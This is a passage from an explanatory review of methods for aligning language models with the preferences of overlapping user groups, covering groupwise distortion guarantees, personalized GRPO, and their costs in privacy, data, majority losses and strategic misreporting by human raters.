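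Proportionality was harder to achieve in a language model. In a test with simulated preferences among ten colours, the highest score was 0.09, so at least one colour appeared less than a tenth as often as it should have. That was better than direct preference optimisation, which scored 0.

### Giving each group its own answer

A model can use information about a user's group to try to give the answers that group prefers, but groups overlap. A 60-year-old mother who works from home belongs to at least four, and those groups may want different things. Training a separate model for every combination of ten groups would take up to 1,024 models, most of which would have little training data.

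Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a method that avoids this. For each group, it keeps a set of probabilities for giving each answer and a weight. Training then repeats these steps:

1. A user arrives, and the method mixes the probabilities recommended by all of that user's groups, according to their weights.
2. The user compares two answers. In one version of the method, the first comes from the mix and the second is a random alternative.
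3. Each of the user's groups shifts its probabilities towards the winning answer. A group gains weight if its recommendations did better than the mix, and loses weight if they did worse.

The finished model averages the mixes from every round.

With enough data, the method guarantees that no fixed mix of answers would be much more popular within any chosen group than the answers the model gives that group's members. This holds for all the groups at once, even when they overlap. If people choose according to the formula that Gölz and colleagues used, the worst-case distortion within each group also approaches the lowest level possible for a whole population. The loss nearly disappears when almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the limit on drift allows the model to give it.

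#### Coffee and blue skies

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and used other people's ratings to measure how well each method served six overlapping groups. One group was everyone, and the others were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They calculated each group's distortion against that group's best fixed mix.

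| Method | Distortion in the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Group-based method | 1.08 |
| Serve each coffee equally often | 1.12 |
| Group-based method with everyone as one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

With a distortion of 1.08, the worst-served group gets about 93% of what its best fixed mix would provide, compared with 78% for Nash learning. But serving every coffee equally often, with no training, achieves 89%. For these groups, most of the improvement over Nash learning comes from not following the overall majority, and knowing their preferences adds only a little.

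Training mattered more in a second test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played people of different ages, educational backgrounds and tastes and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, two of them false. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 for the group-based method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for choosing each answer equally often.

These results assume that people always choose the option they rated higher, a case in which the theoretical guarantee sets no limit on distortion. In simulations with occasional errors in the coffee comparisons (s = 4), worst-group distortion was 1.09 for the group-based method and 1.27 for Nash learning. The group-based method's distortion was far below its guaranteed limit of about 2.07 for that case.

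The design of both tests favoured the method in some respects. The researchers chose groups partly because their preferences differed from the average in a sample set aside for this purpose. The method also had to choose from only four or six fixed options, whereas a language model can write any number of answers.

#### Comparing each group with its own past

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) modifies a common training method that compares an answer's reward with those of other answers to the same request. The modified version instead compares it with past rewards for users who have similar preferences. If answers for one group usually earn 0.3, an answer that earns 0.4 counts as good for that group, even if answers for other users usually earn 0.8.

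In a test where a model had to pick which of four films a user watched next, the method raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8%. The groups came from clustering user profiles, so the method doesn't need labels such as ethnicity, but it does need personal data.

### Costs

#### Knowing who belongs to which group

MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF need to sort raters into groups. Sortition needs raters' demographic details, and the method of Brodkey and colleagues needs group membership both in training and whenever someone uses the model. The committees and the proportional method of Kim and colleagues need neither demographic details nor group membership, which is an advantage because few datasets record them. But without this information, they cannot guarantee anything to a particular group.

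Collecting personal details creates privacy risks. A service that stores users' religion to give them better answers could leak it or use it to treat them worse. Sana and colleagues used only anonymous identifiers for raters and call for strong governance of demographic data. Srewa and colleagues tested a system that keeps each group's preference data on that group's own computers, so the central server receives only scores. This protects individual records during training, but a model that gives each group its own answers must still be given or infer the user's group.

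#### Few comparisons from small groups

Small groups remain hard to serve even with better methods. Under Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee, a group's error depends on how many comparisons its own members supply. If 1% of users belong to a group, a developer who collects comparisons from random users needs about 100 times as many to serve that group as precisely as the population as a whole. Recruiting more of the group's members would be cheaper, if the developer can find them.

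SharedRep-RLHF reduces this problem by also learning from other groups' comparisons, but this helps only with preferences the groups share. If a religious minority's views on one subject are unlike anyone else's, the model cannot learn them from the larger group's data.

#### Losses to the majority

Helping a smaller group can make the majority lose more in total than the smaller group gains. When the council switches from short to medium answers, each person in the smaller group gains 0.6 and each person in the larger group loses 0.4. Because the larger group has more than twice as many members, the average across both groups falls from 0.70 to 0.60. None of the training methods can determine whether that loss is acceptable. A developer could reasonably accept it if the smaller group urgently needs the information, but not if its members merely like longer answers.

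#### Incentives to misreport

Raters who know how a model uses their ratings may exaggerate. Suppose the council asks residents how much they benefit from each answer and maximises the benefit of the worst-served group. The smaller group could claim a benefit of 0.5 from the medium answer when its real benefit is 0.6. It would then appear the worst served, so the model would switch to giving the full answer 9% of the time and the medium answer 91%. The smaller group's real benefit would rise to 0.64, and the larger group's would fall to 0.55.

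Exaggerating too much can backfire. If the smaller group claimed to get only 0.3 from the medium answer, the model would stop giving that answer and split evenly between short and full ones. The smaller group would then get 0.5, less than if it had reported honestly.

Kim and colleagues measured this incentive in their film test by having a group of people who shared a favourite film misreport their other preferences. On average, this raised the probability of recommending the group's favourite by 6.1 percentage points under standard training and 1.2 points under Nash learning. Under one version of their method, the gain was less than 0.1 points. They also prove that under the basic version, a group with 30% of the population cannot raise the probability of its favourite being recommended above 65%, however it answers.

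When a model gives each group its own answers, people have less reason to lie about what they want, because a lie mostly worsens the answers their own group receives. They may still lie about which group they belong to if another group gets better answers.

### Answers for users and decisions about other people

Most of these studies measured how well answers or recommendations matched the preferences of the people receiving them, often using simulated preferences. None measured the fairness of decisions about other people. The experiment by Sana and colleagues comes closest to a public standard of conduct because it used principles chosen by a sample of Americans, but it ranked answers to questions and did not test how a model treats job applicants or borrowers.

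Satisfying every group of users could make such decisions worse. If a company applied MaxMin-RLHF to a hiring tool and grouped its recruiters by their preferences, training would favour the least satisfied recruiters, even if they disliked applicants from a minority. The company could instead group the applicants and maximise the share of qualified people the tool advances from the group where that share is lowest. It would then need evidence of who is qualified, which recruiters' comparisons of answers do not provide.
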